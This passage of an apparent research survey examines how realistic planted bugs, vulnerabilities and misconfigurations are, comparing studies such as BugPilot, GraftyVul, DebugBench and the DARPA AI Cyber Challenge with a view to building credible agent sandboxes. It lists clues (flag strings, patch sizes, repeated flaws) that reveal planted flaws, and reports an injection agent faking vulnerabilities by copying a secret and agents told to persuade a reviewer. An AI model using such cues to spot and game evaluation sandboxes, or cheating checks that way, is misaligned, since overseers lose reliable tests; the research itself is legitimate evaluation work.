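Two other results in the same study weaken these falls as evidence against artificial vulnerabilities. When Chakraborty and colleagues retrained Russell's model on real code, it regained only 4 of the 73 points lost on Chromium and Debian, scoring 15.2%, and 8 of the 46 lost on FFmpeg and QEMU, scoring 45.6%. Devign had learned from real vulnerabilities and still did badly on other projects. The researchers' own version of it scored 57.2% on new functions from FFmpeg and QEMU but 16.7% on Chromium and Debian.

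The F1 score also depends on how common vulnerabilities are. A program that labeled every function vulnerable would score about 17% on Chromium and Debian and 62% on FFmpeg and QEMU. None of the detectors in the table scores higher. Whichever data they were trained on, they learned very little that applied to the real functions.

Duplicate examples were another, simpler cause of the high scores on artificial code. About 69% of the Juliet examples were duplicates after the preparation that Russell's model uses, which includes replacing names with general symbols, so the same example could appear in both training and testing. Chakraborty and colleagues also examined which parts of the code influenced the detectors' decisions. In one case, Russell's model correctly classified a function as vulnerable, but mainly because of two lines unrelated to the vulnerability.

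For someone who injects flaws, irrelevant clues of this kind may matter more than the size of the drop in performance, because a model trained on many flaws from one source can learn to recognise the source.

### BugPilot's four sources of bugs

Newer models work as agents that open files, run tests and edit code until they submit a repair. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) compared four sources of bugs for training such agents. Each task has a faulty repository, a problem description written by a language model, and tests that check the repair.

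- R2E-Gym reverts commits from the history of Python projects. People wrote the code that this restores, but reverting a commit may remove a feature instead of bringing back a bug.
- SWE-smith changes working code by rule, has a model rewrite single functions, or has a model undo an earlier change to the project.
- BugInstruct tells an agent to insert a subtle bug that makes an existing test fail.
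- FeatAdd tells an agent to think of a new feature and add it without breaking anything. If a test fails afterwards, the result becomes a bug for training.

Sonwane and colleagues created BugInstruct and FeatAdd themselves, using Claude Sonnet 4 in 128 repositories prepared for SWE-smith. They argue that FeatAdd imitates how bugs arise in practice, as side effects of other work. In FeatAdd, as with the rewritten functions in *SWE-Hub*, nobody tells the model to make a mistake.

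However, the bugs are not entirely accidental. The instructions require a complex feature with related changes in at least two files. According to the outline of the method, if all the tests still pass, the researchers ask the agent to keep changing the code until a test fails.

The next table shows how many bugs three models repaired. The last row gives their results with the same agent software on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues whose tests also have some flaws.

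| Source | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 63.5% | 32.8% | 68.7% |
| SWE-smith | 65.9% | 29.4% | 77.5% |
| BugInstruct | 54.6% | 13.4% | 67.8% |
| FeatAdd | 41.4% | 18.5% | 53.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 66.9% | 29.3% | 65.7% |

Sonwane and colleagues describe the FeatAdd bugs as the hardest for all three models, though GPT-4o had more trouble with BugInstruct. Difficulty is useful in training, but it doesn't show that a bug is realistic. SWE-smith's bugs were almost exactly as hard as the real issues for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, while BugInstruct's were closest in difficulty to the real issues for GPT-5. FeatAdd's bugs were 11 to 26 points harder than the real ones.

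### How realistic the feature-addition bugs are

The main evidence for FeatAdd's realism is its mix of bug types. Sonwane and colleagues had a language model sort the bugs from all sources into ten types, such as wrong conditions, missing imports and functions that no longer accept the arguments their callers pass. FeatAdd's mix resembled those of SWE-bench and R2E-Gym. SWE-smith had too many wrong conditions, and most of BugInstruct's bugs involved outdated internal state or accidental changes to shared data. The researchers compare the mixes in a chart but do not calculate how much they differ.

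BugInstruct's narrow mix probably comes from its instructions, which are to write bugs that a programmer could diagnose only with a debugger, for example by using global state and shared data. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) instead suggests off-by-one errors, wrong conditions and neglected edge cases in its instructions, which would presumably produce a different mix. The comparison therefore shows that FeatAdd did better than one particular set of instructions for writing bugs, but a different set might also have done better than BugInstruct's.

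Sonwane and colleagues also value FeatAdd's mix of bug types because it is the most even, but real bugs are not evenly spread. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to balance the types when they selected 13,407 real fixes, but logic errors and mismatched interfaces were still the most common.

FeatAdd's changes are also far larger than those in the other sets:

| Average per bug | SWE-bench Verified | R2E-Gym | SWE-smith | BugInstruct | FeatAdd |
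|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the patch | 394 | 353 | 598 | 435 | 4,376 |
| Files changed | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Net lines added | 5.6 | 36.0 | −3.2 | 12.4 | 415.9 |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to FeatAdd. Its patches contain the whole new feature, and about half of their lines are documentation, whereas a SWE-bench patch contains the repair of one issue. A more informative comparison would be with the commits that first introduced real bugs, which may also have been large, or between the smallest repairs that each bug needs. But even without documentation, FeatAdd's patches average 207 lines of code, compared with 9 for SWE-smith. An agent looking for the fault has to search through a lot of new code, which may account for much of the difficulty.

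Some of the published examples are hardly bugs. In one, the agent extended Faker, a library that generates made-up names and addresses, with a new category for technology. An existing test failed because it compares the categories with a fixed list. The bug report describes the unexpected category as the problem, but a developer who had added it on purpose would have updated the list.

In another example, a test in the code-colouring library Pygments failed with a message congratulating the developer on improving a colour contrast and asking them to run a script that updates the stored values. In a third, the reported bug is that the command-line option `-a` no longer causes an error, presumably because the agent had given that option a use. These are three of nine examples. The researchers chose the nine to illustrate different types, so the examples do not show how common such cases are.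 Others look like ordinary mistakes, such as a type checker that keeps objects in memory after the program has finished with them.

Reports like these may also make the tasks harder for the wrong reason. To fix the supposed bug in Faker, an agent has to remove a working feature or hide it from the list.

Injected bugs also differ from real ones because of how researchers select them. SWE-smith, BugInstruct and FeatAdd keep only bugs that make an existing test fail, so none of these bugs is a residual fault, whereas the tests had missed the issues in SWE-bench and somebody had to report them.

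### What the training results add

Sonwane and colleagues then tested whether the bugs were useful for training. They recorded Claude Sonnet 4 repairing bugs and trained two smaller models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B, to imitate the successful attempts. Both models trained first on the same 5,621 attempts on R2E-Gym and SWE-smith bugs, then on about 1,200 more attempts from a single source.

The table gives the share of issues in SWE-bench Verified that each model solved, averaged over three runs. In reinforcement learning, the model tries to repair the bugs itself and learns from whether the tests pass.

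| Training | 32B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 25.0% | 18.3% |
| First stage only | 49.9% | 41.1% |
| Then R2E-Gym | 50.7% | – |
| Then SWE-smith | 50.5% | – |
| Then BugInstruct | 49.9% | – |
| Then FeatAdd | 51.9% | 40.4% |
| Then FeatAdd, by reinforcement learning | 52.4% | 42.2% |
| All the data except BugInstruct, by imitation | 54.6% | 45.3% |

The 32B model solved 1.2 to 2.1 percentage points more issues, or 6 to 10 of the 500, after training on FeatAdd bugs than after training on the other sources. If a model solves half of 500 issues, the standard error of a single run is about 2.2 points. Averaging three runs on the same issues makes the comparison more precise, but the results tables do not show how much the runs varied. The 14B model did slightly worse after imitating attempts on FeatAdd bugs. FeatAdd's advantage over other injected bugs is therefore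 small and may not exist for smaller models.

The higher scores further down the table are not good evidence for FeatAdd either. The researchers used no other source of bugs for reinforcement learning, so any set of suitable difficulty might have produced the same gain. The final models also learned from more attempts in total, and the paper doesn't compare them with models trained on an equally large set without FeatAdd. The abstract reports 54.6% for the 14B model as well, but the tables give 45.3%.

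If FeatAdd was useful because of its large changes across several files, it should have helped most with real issues of that kind. On the 40 SWE-bench issues that involve more than one file, the 32B model solved 1.7% after training on FeatAdd and 2.5% after training on R2E-Gym or SWE-smith. The difference is less than one issue per run, so these results neither support nor rule out such a benefit.

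The choice of teacher mattered much more than the source of the bugs. Sonwane and colleagues also trained the 32B model on successful attempts by GPT-5 and GPT-4o, in a setting similar to the first stage. The model solved 31.4% of the real issues with GPT-5 as the teacher and 21.6% with GPT-4o, compared with 49.9% with Claude. The researchers think Claude was the better teacher because it explained more of what it was doing. The results of a transfer experiment with agents therefore depend on the recorded attempts as well as the bugs, and a difference of one or two points between bug sources could easily come from the attempts. The models also imitated only successful repairs, so they learned nothing from the many FeatAdd bugs that Claude failed to solve.

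The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) argues that injected defects differ from real issues because they are defined by the injected change rather than by something a user noticed. It reports that recent projects therefore mix injected and real tasks. BugPilot's best result also came from a mixture, though its design doesn't separate the effect of the data's variety from the effect of its amount.

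### Successors to BugPilot

Chen, Zhang and colleagues repeated the FeatAdd method with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for SWE-at-Scale. They started from the repositories and files in SWE-bench Verified, so their bugs are more directly comparable with real issues than those in *BugPilot*. Four recent models solved 38% to 62% of the FeatAdd bugs and 70% to 97% of the real issues. The FeatAdd bugs were again harder, although the models may have seen some of the real fixes, which are public, in training.

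The other part of BugPilot's result held up less well, because FeatAdd's bugs were not consistently harder than those from SWE-smith's methods. For one of the four models, GLM-5.3-Flash, they were the easiest of all the synthetic bugs. Judging by the reported percentages, the sample seems to have included only about 29 FeatAdd bugs, so this is weak evidence either way. The method also used many tokens, an average of 2.29 million per bug, partly because adding a feature often breaks nothing.

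SWE-at-Scale reverses real fixes, as SemSeed does, but trains a language model on the reversed fixes. The model receives a correct file and writes a change that introduces a bug. In a second version, it only describes the change, and another model implements it without being told that it introduces a bug. The changes average about 19 lines, compared with 14 in SWE-bench Verified, so they are much closer in size to real ones than FeatAdd's are.

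Three engineers compared the injected bugs with real ones from the same context and judged which they would be more likely to meet in practice. They chose the injected bug in 55.9% of cases for the first version and 61.2% for the second. Perfect imitations should be chosen about 50% of the time, so the higher figure may mean that the injected bugs match engineers' expectations better than real bugs do. Both versions are further from SWE-bench Verified in difficulty than FeatAdd is. The four models solved only 17% to 48% of SWE-at-Scale's bugs. Chen and colleagues treat this difficulty as a strength, and compare the bugs with a set of harder, expert-designed tasks. Their comparisons do not include an agent trained on the new bugs, so they don't show whether the greater realism would help with real issues.

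*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest sign that useful bugs need not be realistic. The researchers trained a single model both to insert bugs and to repair them. When the model inserts a bug, it also removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it, so the remaining tests miss the bug as they would a residual fault. The researchers delete the version history before the repair begins so that the model can't look up the original code.

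When simply asked for bugs, the model made superficial one-line changes and learned little from them. *SWE-Hub* reports a similar problem with simple mutations such as flipped comparisons. To avoid this, Wei and colleagues told the model to remove substantial pieces of code or undo earlier changes, while keeping the program able to run. They also turned its failed repairs into new bugs, which are closer to accidental ones.

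The reward for inserting a bug depends on the share s of repair attempts that succeed. It is −1 if the bug fails the validity checks and −0.8 if either all or none of the attempts succeed. Otherwise it is

1 − 1.8s

A bug that the model repairs in one of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.775, while one that it repairs in six of eight earns −0.35. The model therefore learns to insert bugs that are difficult but possible to repair, but the formula does not reward making them look real.

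This training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of real tasks. Throughout training, the model did better than a version trained on issues and tests that people had written or selected. Yet Wei and colleagues call the bugs made by removing code less natural than real ones. Part of the advantage probably came from a steady supply of new bugs of the right difficulty, since training only on bugs from earlier rounds worked less well. A gain from training on injected bugs is therefore poor evidence that they resemble real ones, and it doesn't show whether an agent would think they were accidental.

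## Whether readers can tell planted flaws from real ones

A person or model reading code that contains a planted flaw may miss the flaw, take it for an ordinary mistake, or suspect that somebody planted it. Most studies measure only how often readers notice planted flaws, so a flaw can seem realistic just because readers often miss it.

A flaw that is easier to find can also be easier to mistake for a real one. If an access check lets in anyone who leaves the password empty, most reviewers would find the flaw quickly and believe that a programmer had forgotten the case. If the check instead lets in anyone whose password, after several rounds of scrambling, equals a fixed number, fewer reviewers would work out what the code does, but those who did would know that nobody writes such a thing by accident.

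A sandbox needs flaws that the agent will find and take for accidents, so both questions matter there.

### How often models miss real bugs and mutants

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tests how well language models review hardware designs. The designs are modules of 6 to 134 lines in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. A model receives a specification and one module, and classifies the module as correct or buggy. Mahmud collected 114 pairs of modules, one correct and one buggy for the same specification, and checked every pair by simulation.

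For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had a mutant of the correct module, made with a single mutation operator. Twelve models judged all 42 real bugs and all 42 mutants, which gives 504 judgements of each kind. The models missed the real bug in 28 judgements (5.6%) and the mutant in 9 (1.8%).

These real bugs are an unusual kind. They come from Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of code-writing models that failed at exercises from a standard Verilog benchmark. Nobody intended the bugs, so they count as real faults, but they are not the mistakes of hardware engineers. They had not escaped any testing either, since a simulation had already exposed them. (The full set of 114 also includes 17 bugs that engineers injected by hand, but the matched comparison doesn't use those.)

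The difference between 28 and 9 is also less certain than it would be with 504 independent judgements, because all twelve models judged the same 42 designs and one difficult bug can add up to twelve misses. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, accounts for 9 of the 28 missed real bugs and 4 of the 9 missed mutants. Without it, the counts are 19 and 5 out of 462. Ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than mutants, so the direction is fairly consistent. But no model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the two sets after Mahmud corrected for the number of tests.

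Mahmud suggests that a mutant is easier to spot because it changes one visible token, whereas a model's bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. That is plausible, but the surrounding code differs as well as the bug. The mutant is a copy of the reference module with one alteration, while the real bug comes in a whole module written by a model, which may be harder to review whatever bug it contains.

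Some mutants were about as hard to spot as the real bugs. Mahmud used 50 mutants, including eight for designs outside the matched comparison, and the twelve models missed them in ten of 600 judgements. Six of the ten misses involved an operator that swaps the two outcomes of a conditional expression. The models missed 5.0% of these mutants, close to the 5.6% for real bugs, but none of the mutants made by swapping a logical connective. With so few misses, this is only weak evidence that the choice of operator matters.

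An earlier version of the data overstated how many bugs the models missed. In six of the original 120 pairs, the supposedly buggy module was equivalent to the correct one. In three of these, the logic was identical but the code contained an explicit delay, so its output arrived too late for the simulation's clock. The models were right to accept these modules, yet the six pairs accounted for 59 of the 118 bugs that they seemed to have missed. One code generator's bugs had looked like a blind spot because most models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of them, but all of those misses came from the delays. Anyone measuring how often an agent misses planted flaws should therefore check beforehand that the flaws are real.

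The share of missed bugs can also be misleading on its own, because a reviewer that calls everything buggy would miss no bugs. Over the 114 pairs, the models rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted buggy ones 59 times. Mahmud then asked the models to write their reasoning before the verdict instead of after it. The table shows the effect on three of them.

| Model | Order of the answer | Buggy modules accepted | Correct modules rejected |
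|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | verdict first | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | reasoning first | 8.8% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | verdict first | 2.6% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | reasoning first | 14.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | verdict first | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | reasoning first | 0.0% | 3.5% |

The two GPT models missed more bugs after the change, but their overall accuracy rose by 16 and 12 percentage points. They had caught so many bugs before partly because they flagged most of the code as buggy. The same problem would arise if someone asked a model whether a flaw was planted. A model that labeled most flaws as planted would catch every planted one but also mislabel most of the real ones.

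A reviewer can correctly label a module as buggy without finding the bug. Mahmud had two other models compare the explanation for each correct "buggy" verdict with the actual defect, and a person checked the explanations that the models marked as false. About 94% of the explanations named the real defect, but Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy modules as buggy and correctly explained only 41%. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module that had a faulty reset, but their explanations cited a piece of valid syntax and never mentioned the reset.

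The models' only task in this study was to judge whether the module did what the specification required. A model may have noticed that a flipped comparison looked like a mutation, but the task did not require or reward noticing this.

### Flaws that experts planted for a contest

Mutants are crude, so flaws that security experts write by hand are a better test of how credible a planted flaw can be. The largest recent set comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours searching open-source programs for vulnerabilities and trying to repair them without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), some of whom had organised the contest or competed in it, analysed the results in *SoK*.

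The scored part of the final contained 63 vulnerabilities in 24 projects. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, basing them on historical vulnerabilities, so that the answers would not be in language models' training data. A few were real vulnerabilities found while the organisers were preparing the contest.

To test how hard the flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel after the contest, without any language model. They fuzzed only the entry points that led to a known flaw, for up to six hours each on 16 processor cores, and combined the results of three runs. The table compares these results with what the finalists found. Its last row is derived from the others.

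| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored vulnerabilities | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by plain fuzzing | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Missed by plain fuzzing, found by at least one finalist | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Plain fuzzing found 75% of the flaws in C but only 17% of those in Java. The Java programs often expect structured input such as XML, which random changes tend to break, and many of their flaws make the program hang or run out of memory instead of crashing.

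Many of the flaws in C were easy because the organisers wanted them to be. According to their notes, they planted the flaws in the network analyser Wireshark, the proxy Shadowsocks and the Linux system manager systemd to test repairs and the sorting of duplicate reports. These projects contain 21 of the 40 flaws in C. The high detection rate therefore reflects what the organisers chose to plant and is not evidence that experts can only write easy flaws.

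The finalists also found 25 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, in 10 projects. This does not show whether planted or real flaws are easier to find, because nobody knows how many unplanted vulnerabilities the projects contained. The finalists found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, or 54%, but the 25 unplanted ones could be half of a total of 50 or 2.5% of a total of 1,000.

Estimating the total from the planted flaws would mean assuming that planted and real flaws are equally easy to find, which is the question here. The searches also differed. The 34 came from plain fuzzing in a laboratory, aimed at places with a planted flaw, and each run stopped early once it had found every flaw planted there. The 25 came from seven complete systems that also used language models and had to search whole projects. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, had already fuzzed many of these projects for years,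 so the easiest real vulnerabilities were probably gone.

The contest shows that a planted flaw can be hard to trigger but easy to recognise in the code. Zhang and colleagues describe three of the planted vulnerabilities as backdoors, which are hidden ways in that someone builds on purpose. They were in the style of a capture-the-flag contest, in which players prove that they have broken into a system by retrieving a secret string, the flag. The three were in the download tool curl, in systemd and in Commons Compress, a Java library for archive files, and each carried a "flag" string that gave it away to anyone who saw it in the code. Plain fuzzing missed the ones in curl and Commons Compress, because the first required input in a particular format and a mathematical condition guarded the second.

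Zhang and colleagues also asked two coding agents to repair each flaw, given an input that triggered it. The labelled backdoors were among the easy cases because the agents only had to delete them. An agent that deletes a whole block may well have concluded that the code had no legitimate purpose. It may also have just removed the code that caused the failure, and the researchers had no reason to find out which. All the teams knew that the organisers had planted flaws, and systems were not penalised for recognising one.

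### Vulnerabilities that agents graft into working programs

Experts are expensive, and a developer who needs hundreds of sandbox tasks will probably let models write the flaws. Ram, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *GraftyVul*, describe a system that takes a real vulnerability from one program and builds a similar one into another. Most of its originals come from Nullify, a security company that scans its clients' code, and five small applications in different languages serve as hosts. The work goes through four steps:

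1. Planning. One agent traces how untrusted data reaches the dangerous operation in the original program. Another writes instructions for adding a comparable feature, with the same weakness, to the host program.
2. Injection. A third agent writes the code and may submit it only when all the host's existing tests pass.
3. Exploit. Before the work starts, a script hides a secret string in the running application. A fourth agent writes an attack that has to read or change the secret, and that must succeed on the altered program and fail on the original.
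4. Review. A fifth agent checks that the attack really uses the new vulnerability, that the code meets the planner's criteria and that the vulnerability corresponds to the original one.

If a check fails, the agents receive the reason and try again, up to three times. One of the published examples began as a vulnerability in a service that creates databases for its users. The service built a database command from text that the caller supplied. Ram and colleagues show how their system reproduced this in a web application that creates accounts for new tenants. Simplified, the two commands are:

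```
original:  CREATE USER {db_username} WITH PASSWORD '{db_pwd}';
grafted:   CREATE ROLE {role_name} WITH PASSWORD '{role_password}' LOGIN;
```

The program replaces each name in braces with what the caller sends. If the password contains a quotation mark, the database treats the mark as the end of the password and runs whatever comes next as a new command. The attack uses this to read the secret. Programmers have made this mistake for decades, and nothing in the grafted line suggests that anyone planted it.

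Of 1,361 completed attempts, 301 produced a vulnerability that passed every automatic check. People who inspected these found that 89 were fakes, leaving 212. In the fakes, the injection agent had found the secret in the running environment and written it directly into the new code, so the attack could retrieve it without exploiting any real weakness. Ram and colleagues call these samples contrived and compare them to capture-the-flag puzzles.

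To test whether the grafted vulnerabilities still resembled their originals, three annotators tried to match 42 samples to a list of 10 original vulnerabilities. Two annotators were doctoral students in computer science and the third was a security engineer at Nullify. On average, they matched 59.5% of the samples correctly, compared with 10% expected from guessing. An automatic method that compared written summaries of the vulnerabilities had many more originals to choose from. It ranked the right one first for 16% of the 212 samples, compared with about 0.5% expected from guessing.

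This is good evidence that the system preserves a vulnerability's mechanism, but we can learn little from it about whether a sample would pass as an accident. All 42 samples were planted, so the annotators had no real flaws to distinguish them from. They could have matched every sample correctly and still found all of them artificial. For example, a function named `sql_injection_demo` would be easy to match to its original but wouldn't look like a mistake. A graft that drifted away from its original might look natural and be impossible to match.

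The ideal score in GraftyVul's test is 100%, because every sample would then be recognisable as a version of its original. If readers instead had to tell planted flaws from real ones, with equal numbers of each, the ideal score would be 50%, the same as guessing.

An experiment by Ram and colleagues comes a little closer to the question. They told the injection agent to cheat in one of four ways, using six original vulnerabilities, and counted how many bad samples passed the checks. The last column excludes samples that turned out to be good despite the instructions.

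| What the injection agent had to do | Passed the checks | Passed and really were bad |
|---|---|---|
| Add some trivial vulnerability and ignore the plan | 17% | 8.5% |
| Add a vulnerability of another type | 39% | 11.1% |
| Make cosmetic changes without any vulnerability | 11% | 0% |
| Add an obvious, contrived vulnerability and persuade the reviewer to accept it | 44% | 33.3% |

Contrived vulnerabilities were the hardest to keep out. This may be because none of the review agent's three general criteria covers whether a programmer might have written the code by mistake. A contrived flaw can still be exploitable, follow the plan and share the original's mechanism. The percentages are rough because there were only six originals. Still, developers can't count on such a pipeline to remove unconvincing flaws unless the reviewer is instructed to look for them.

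To check that the published code would not reveal which client a vulnerability came from, the researchers trained classifiers to guess the client from the text of the changes. The most accurate one was right 66% of the time, compared with 64% for always naming the most common client. The same method with "planted" and "real" as the labels would be a discrimination test with a machine as the reader. The result for clients does not predict how such a test would turn out, because one model wrote the code in all of these samples, whichever client the original came from.

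### Asking a judge which bug is more realistic

An easier approach is to ask for an opinion. For *DebugBench*, Tian, Ye and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 insert bugs into solutions to LeetCode programming exercises, producing 4,253 buggy programs. To address doubts about realism, they compared some of these bugs with bugs from QuixBugs, a set of 40 small programs whose bugs come from a programming contest. They showed a model one bug from each set, both of the same type and each with an explanation, and asked which was more likely to occur in practice.

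GPT-4 chose the DebugBench bug as more realistic than the QuixBugs bug in 57.1% of 420 comparisons, and Claude 3 Sonnet did so in 53.1%. Tian and colleagues concluded that the DebugBench bugs were at least as realistic as those in QuixBugs, and more realistic in this comparison.

Both models are now long out of date, but a newer judge would not solve the main problems. GPT-4 was judging its own work, and it had the clearer preference for DebugBench. Mahmud measured this kind of favouritism in newer models. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 assessed explanations from various reviewers, each rated models from its own company more favourably, by up to 9 percentage points. Claude's preference in the DebugBench comparison could easily be chance. If the comparisons were independent, a judge with no preference would usually land within about five points of 50%. The real margin of error is wider,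 because each QuixBugs program appeared in several comparisons.

The order of the options can influence a judge too. Mahmud also showed the reviewers both modules of a pair at once and then swapped their order. Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer for 20 of the 114 pairs, usually in favour of whichever module came first. Tian and colleagues guarded against this by switching the order.

The comparison also left out many of the bugs whose realism is most doubtful. DebugBench includes missing colons, unclosed strings and other errors that stop a program from running. Programmers often make such mistakes but correct them within seconds, so they rarely reach code that anyone else reads. Tian and colleagues compared only bugs of matching types, and QuixBugs has none of this kind.

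In their own inspection, three experienced programmers checked a sample and accepted 93.2% of it as similar to bugs in practice and free of obvious clues. One of the rejected bugs was an undefined variable that GPT-4 had named `undefined`. Another bug in the dataset is a call to a nonexistent method named `doSomething()`. The category of error is correct, but hardly anyone would leave that call in by accident.

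Even an impartial judge can only rate how well a bug matches the judge's expectations. It might well rate the Defects4J fault that multiplied two integers to check for zero as less likely than a textbook off-by-one error, although a programmer really wrote that fault. People have similar expectations, which may be why the engineers in the *SWE-at-Scale* comparison preferred the injected bugs. A high score may therefore mean that the injected bugs are typical of real ones, or only that they match a stereotype.

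### Clues that come from outside the flaw

None of these four studies gave readers a mixture of planted and real flaws and asked which were which, so none measured how often a capable model would recognise a planted flaw. *SWE-at-Scale* came nearest, but the engineers judged how likely each bug was, not whether somebody had planted it. The studies do show several clues that a capable model could use, many of which have little to do with the flaw itself.

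Some clues exist because the experimenter needs proof that the flaw works, including the "flag" strings in the DARPA contest, the copied secrets in GraftyVul, and the functions that LAVA names after itself. Removing such a label from the code may not be enough. In GraftyVul's example with the tenant accounts, the vulnerable line looks harmless, but the secret is stored in the database as an event of type `flag_event`. An agent that looked through the data could guess the purpose of the exercise before finding any flaw.

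The size of a change can be another clue. In about two thirds of the contest's scored tasks, the systems had to look for vulnerabilities in a set of recent changes to a project. According to Zhang and colleagues, the sets with a planted flaw had 163 to 1,407 lines, while those without one had about 3,200 to more than a million. A system designed to use this difference could have told the two apart by counting lines. Zhang and colleagues do not report that any system did so, and the teams may not have known about the difference. An agent that works through many tasks from one source could learn such a pattern.

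Repetition can also suggest that flaws were planted. The five flaws in Shadowsocks were the same memory error at different places in one long function. Three of the systems repaired some of these flaws without an input that triggered them, because they recognised the pattern and corrected every instance at once. A reader who already suspects that one of the errors was planted will suspect the rest. Repetition alone would not prove it, though, because programmers also repeat their own mistakes, particularly when they copy code.

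Dataset designers remove some clues, mainly those that would make the flaw easier to find. Mahmud dropped eight items because a hint in the specification or a comment revealed the answer, and Tian and colleagues filtered out programs with comments that pointed to the bug. Neither needed to check whether the code still looked artificial to someone who had found the bug. A sandbox developer has to remove clues that would make the code look artificial to an agent that has found the flaw, because those agents are the most likely to exploit or report it.

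## Misconfigurations and grading shortcuts, real and planted

Besides program code, an agent sandbox contains configuration files, which set how programs run, and tests or other checks that determine whether the agent has succeeded. Developers can plant flaws in both, but research on mutants and injected vulnerabilities mostly leaves out these flaws.

A misconfiguration is a setting that makes a program fail, run badly or expose something it should protect, even if the code is correct. Whether a setting is wrong often depends on what the program is for, so misconfigurations can be harder to recognise than faults in code.

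### What field studies found

*An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) examined 546 real misconfigurations, 309 from customers of a commercial storage system and the rest from four open-source systems. Most were mistakes in setting a parameter, a named value in a configuration file. The others included incompatible software and badly configured components.

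Yin and colleagues divided the parameter mistakes into illegal and legal values. An illegal value breaks one of the program's rules, for example by containing capital letters where only lower case is allowed. A legal value follows the rules but is wrong for the user's purpose. The table shows the shares they reported for each system.

| System | Cases | Parameter mistakes | Legal values among these |
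|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial storage system | 309 | 79.6% | 46.3% |
| CentOS (operating system) | 60 | 70.0% | 61.9% |
| MySQL (database) | 55 | 85.5% | 51.1% |
| Apache (web server) | 60 | 83.4% | 54.0% |
| OpenLDAP (user directory) | 62 | 79.0% | 46.9% |

These shares imply that 214 of the 434 parameter mistakes, or 49%, were legal values. Some of the illegal values also look harmless on their own. In one example, the web language PHP could keep 400 database connections open while MySQL accepted only 300. Either setting would be fine if the other were changed to match. The researchers counted such inconsistencies as illegal, and they made up 12.2% to 29.7% of the parameter mistakes.

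MySQL's `autocommit` setting shows that a valid value can still be a misconfiguration. When it is on, the database commits each command as a separate transaction, which is safe but can be slow. *Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration in Large Systems* (Hu, Huang and Huang, 2020) found that the setting made little difference when most commands read data, but cut performance by a factor of six when most inserted data. It is on by default, so an administrator can make this mistake without editing the configuration file.

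Hu and colleagues also describe an outage that began with a reasonable change. An engineer made request tracing adjustable and set the rate to 1.0, expecting this to trace all requests from internal users, as before. Because of a detail in the code, it traced every request from every user and overloaded the web servers and databases. The engineer had first tried the setting on a small test cluster, where it increased traffic only slightly. According to Hu and colleagues, Facebook found that more than half of the misconfigurations behind its high-impact incidents in a three-month period were valid settings.

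The study by Yin and colleagues covers only misconfigurations that users reported. If a server fails to start and the error message identifies the faulty line, the user can usually correct it without asking for help. Illegal values are therefore probably more common among all misconfigurations than among the reported ones. This bias is useful for imitating misconfigurations in a running system, because it removes many of the mistakes that people correct at once. But the sample also misses dangerous settings that cause no failure for users to report, such as permissions that let too many people read a customer's files.

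### Weaknesses in infrastructure scripts

One way to find these quieter mistakes is to read the files. Rahman, Parnin and Williams (2019), in *The Seven Sins*, did this for infrastructure scripts, which set up servers automatically. They read 1,726 scripts for the tool Puppet and identified seven "security smells", recurring patterns that suggest a security weakness:

- a default user with administrator rights;
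- an empty password;
- a password, user name or other secret written into the script;
- a service that accepts connections from any network;
- a comment about a defect, missing function or weakness;
- a web connection without encryption;
- a weak method of cryptography.

The researchers then wrote a program to look for these patterns and ran it on 15,232 scripts. It found 21,201 occurrences, including 1,326 passwords written into scripts. They reported 1,000 randomly chosen occurrences to the developers and received 212 responses. In 148 of these, the developers agreed that the script needed fixing. Secrets written into scripts remained there for a median of 20 months and a maximum of 98.

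These figures show that such weaknesses can last for years in real projects, but not every weakness counted is necessarily a mistake. Developers disagreed with about 30% of the reports they answered, and their views on the 788 they ignored are unknown. Patel (2021), in a review also called *The Seven Sins*, gives the program's precision and recall as 0.99 on 140 scripts that graduate students had checked by hand. These scores show that the program finds the patterns it was written to find, but whether a pattern is dangerous depends on how the rest of the system uses the value.

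An example from an open-source project, which Bhuiyan (2020) reproduces, shows the difficulty. Shortened, it reads:

```
http-socket => '0.0.0.0:5668',
cron { 'proxydb-bak':
  ensure => present,
  user   => 'root',
}
```

A service set to the address `0.0.0.0` accepts connections through all of the machine's network interfaces. This is normal for a public website but risky for an internal database, so the line alone doesn't show whether somebody made a mistake. Bhuiyan also marks a hard-coded secret in the example, apparently the line that runs a backup as the user `root`. The label is correct by the study's own rules, because in a blog post Rahman (2019) includes user names in the definition, although `root` is the standard name of the Linux administrator account and is hardly secret.

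The smell for comments also matters for planted flaws because designers of bug datasets remove comments that point to a bug, while real scripts contain comments in which developers admit that something is insecure or unfinished. So a note beside a weak setting may help an agent find the flaw without making it look planted. A note that explains exactly how to exploit the setting would be much less natural.

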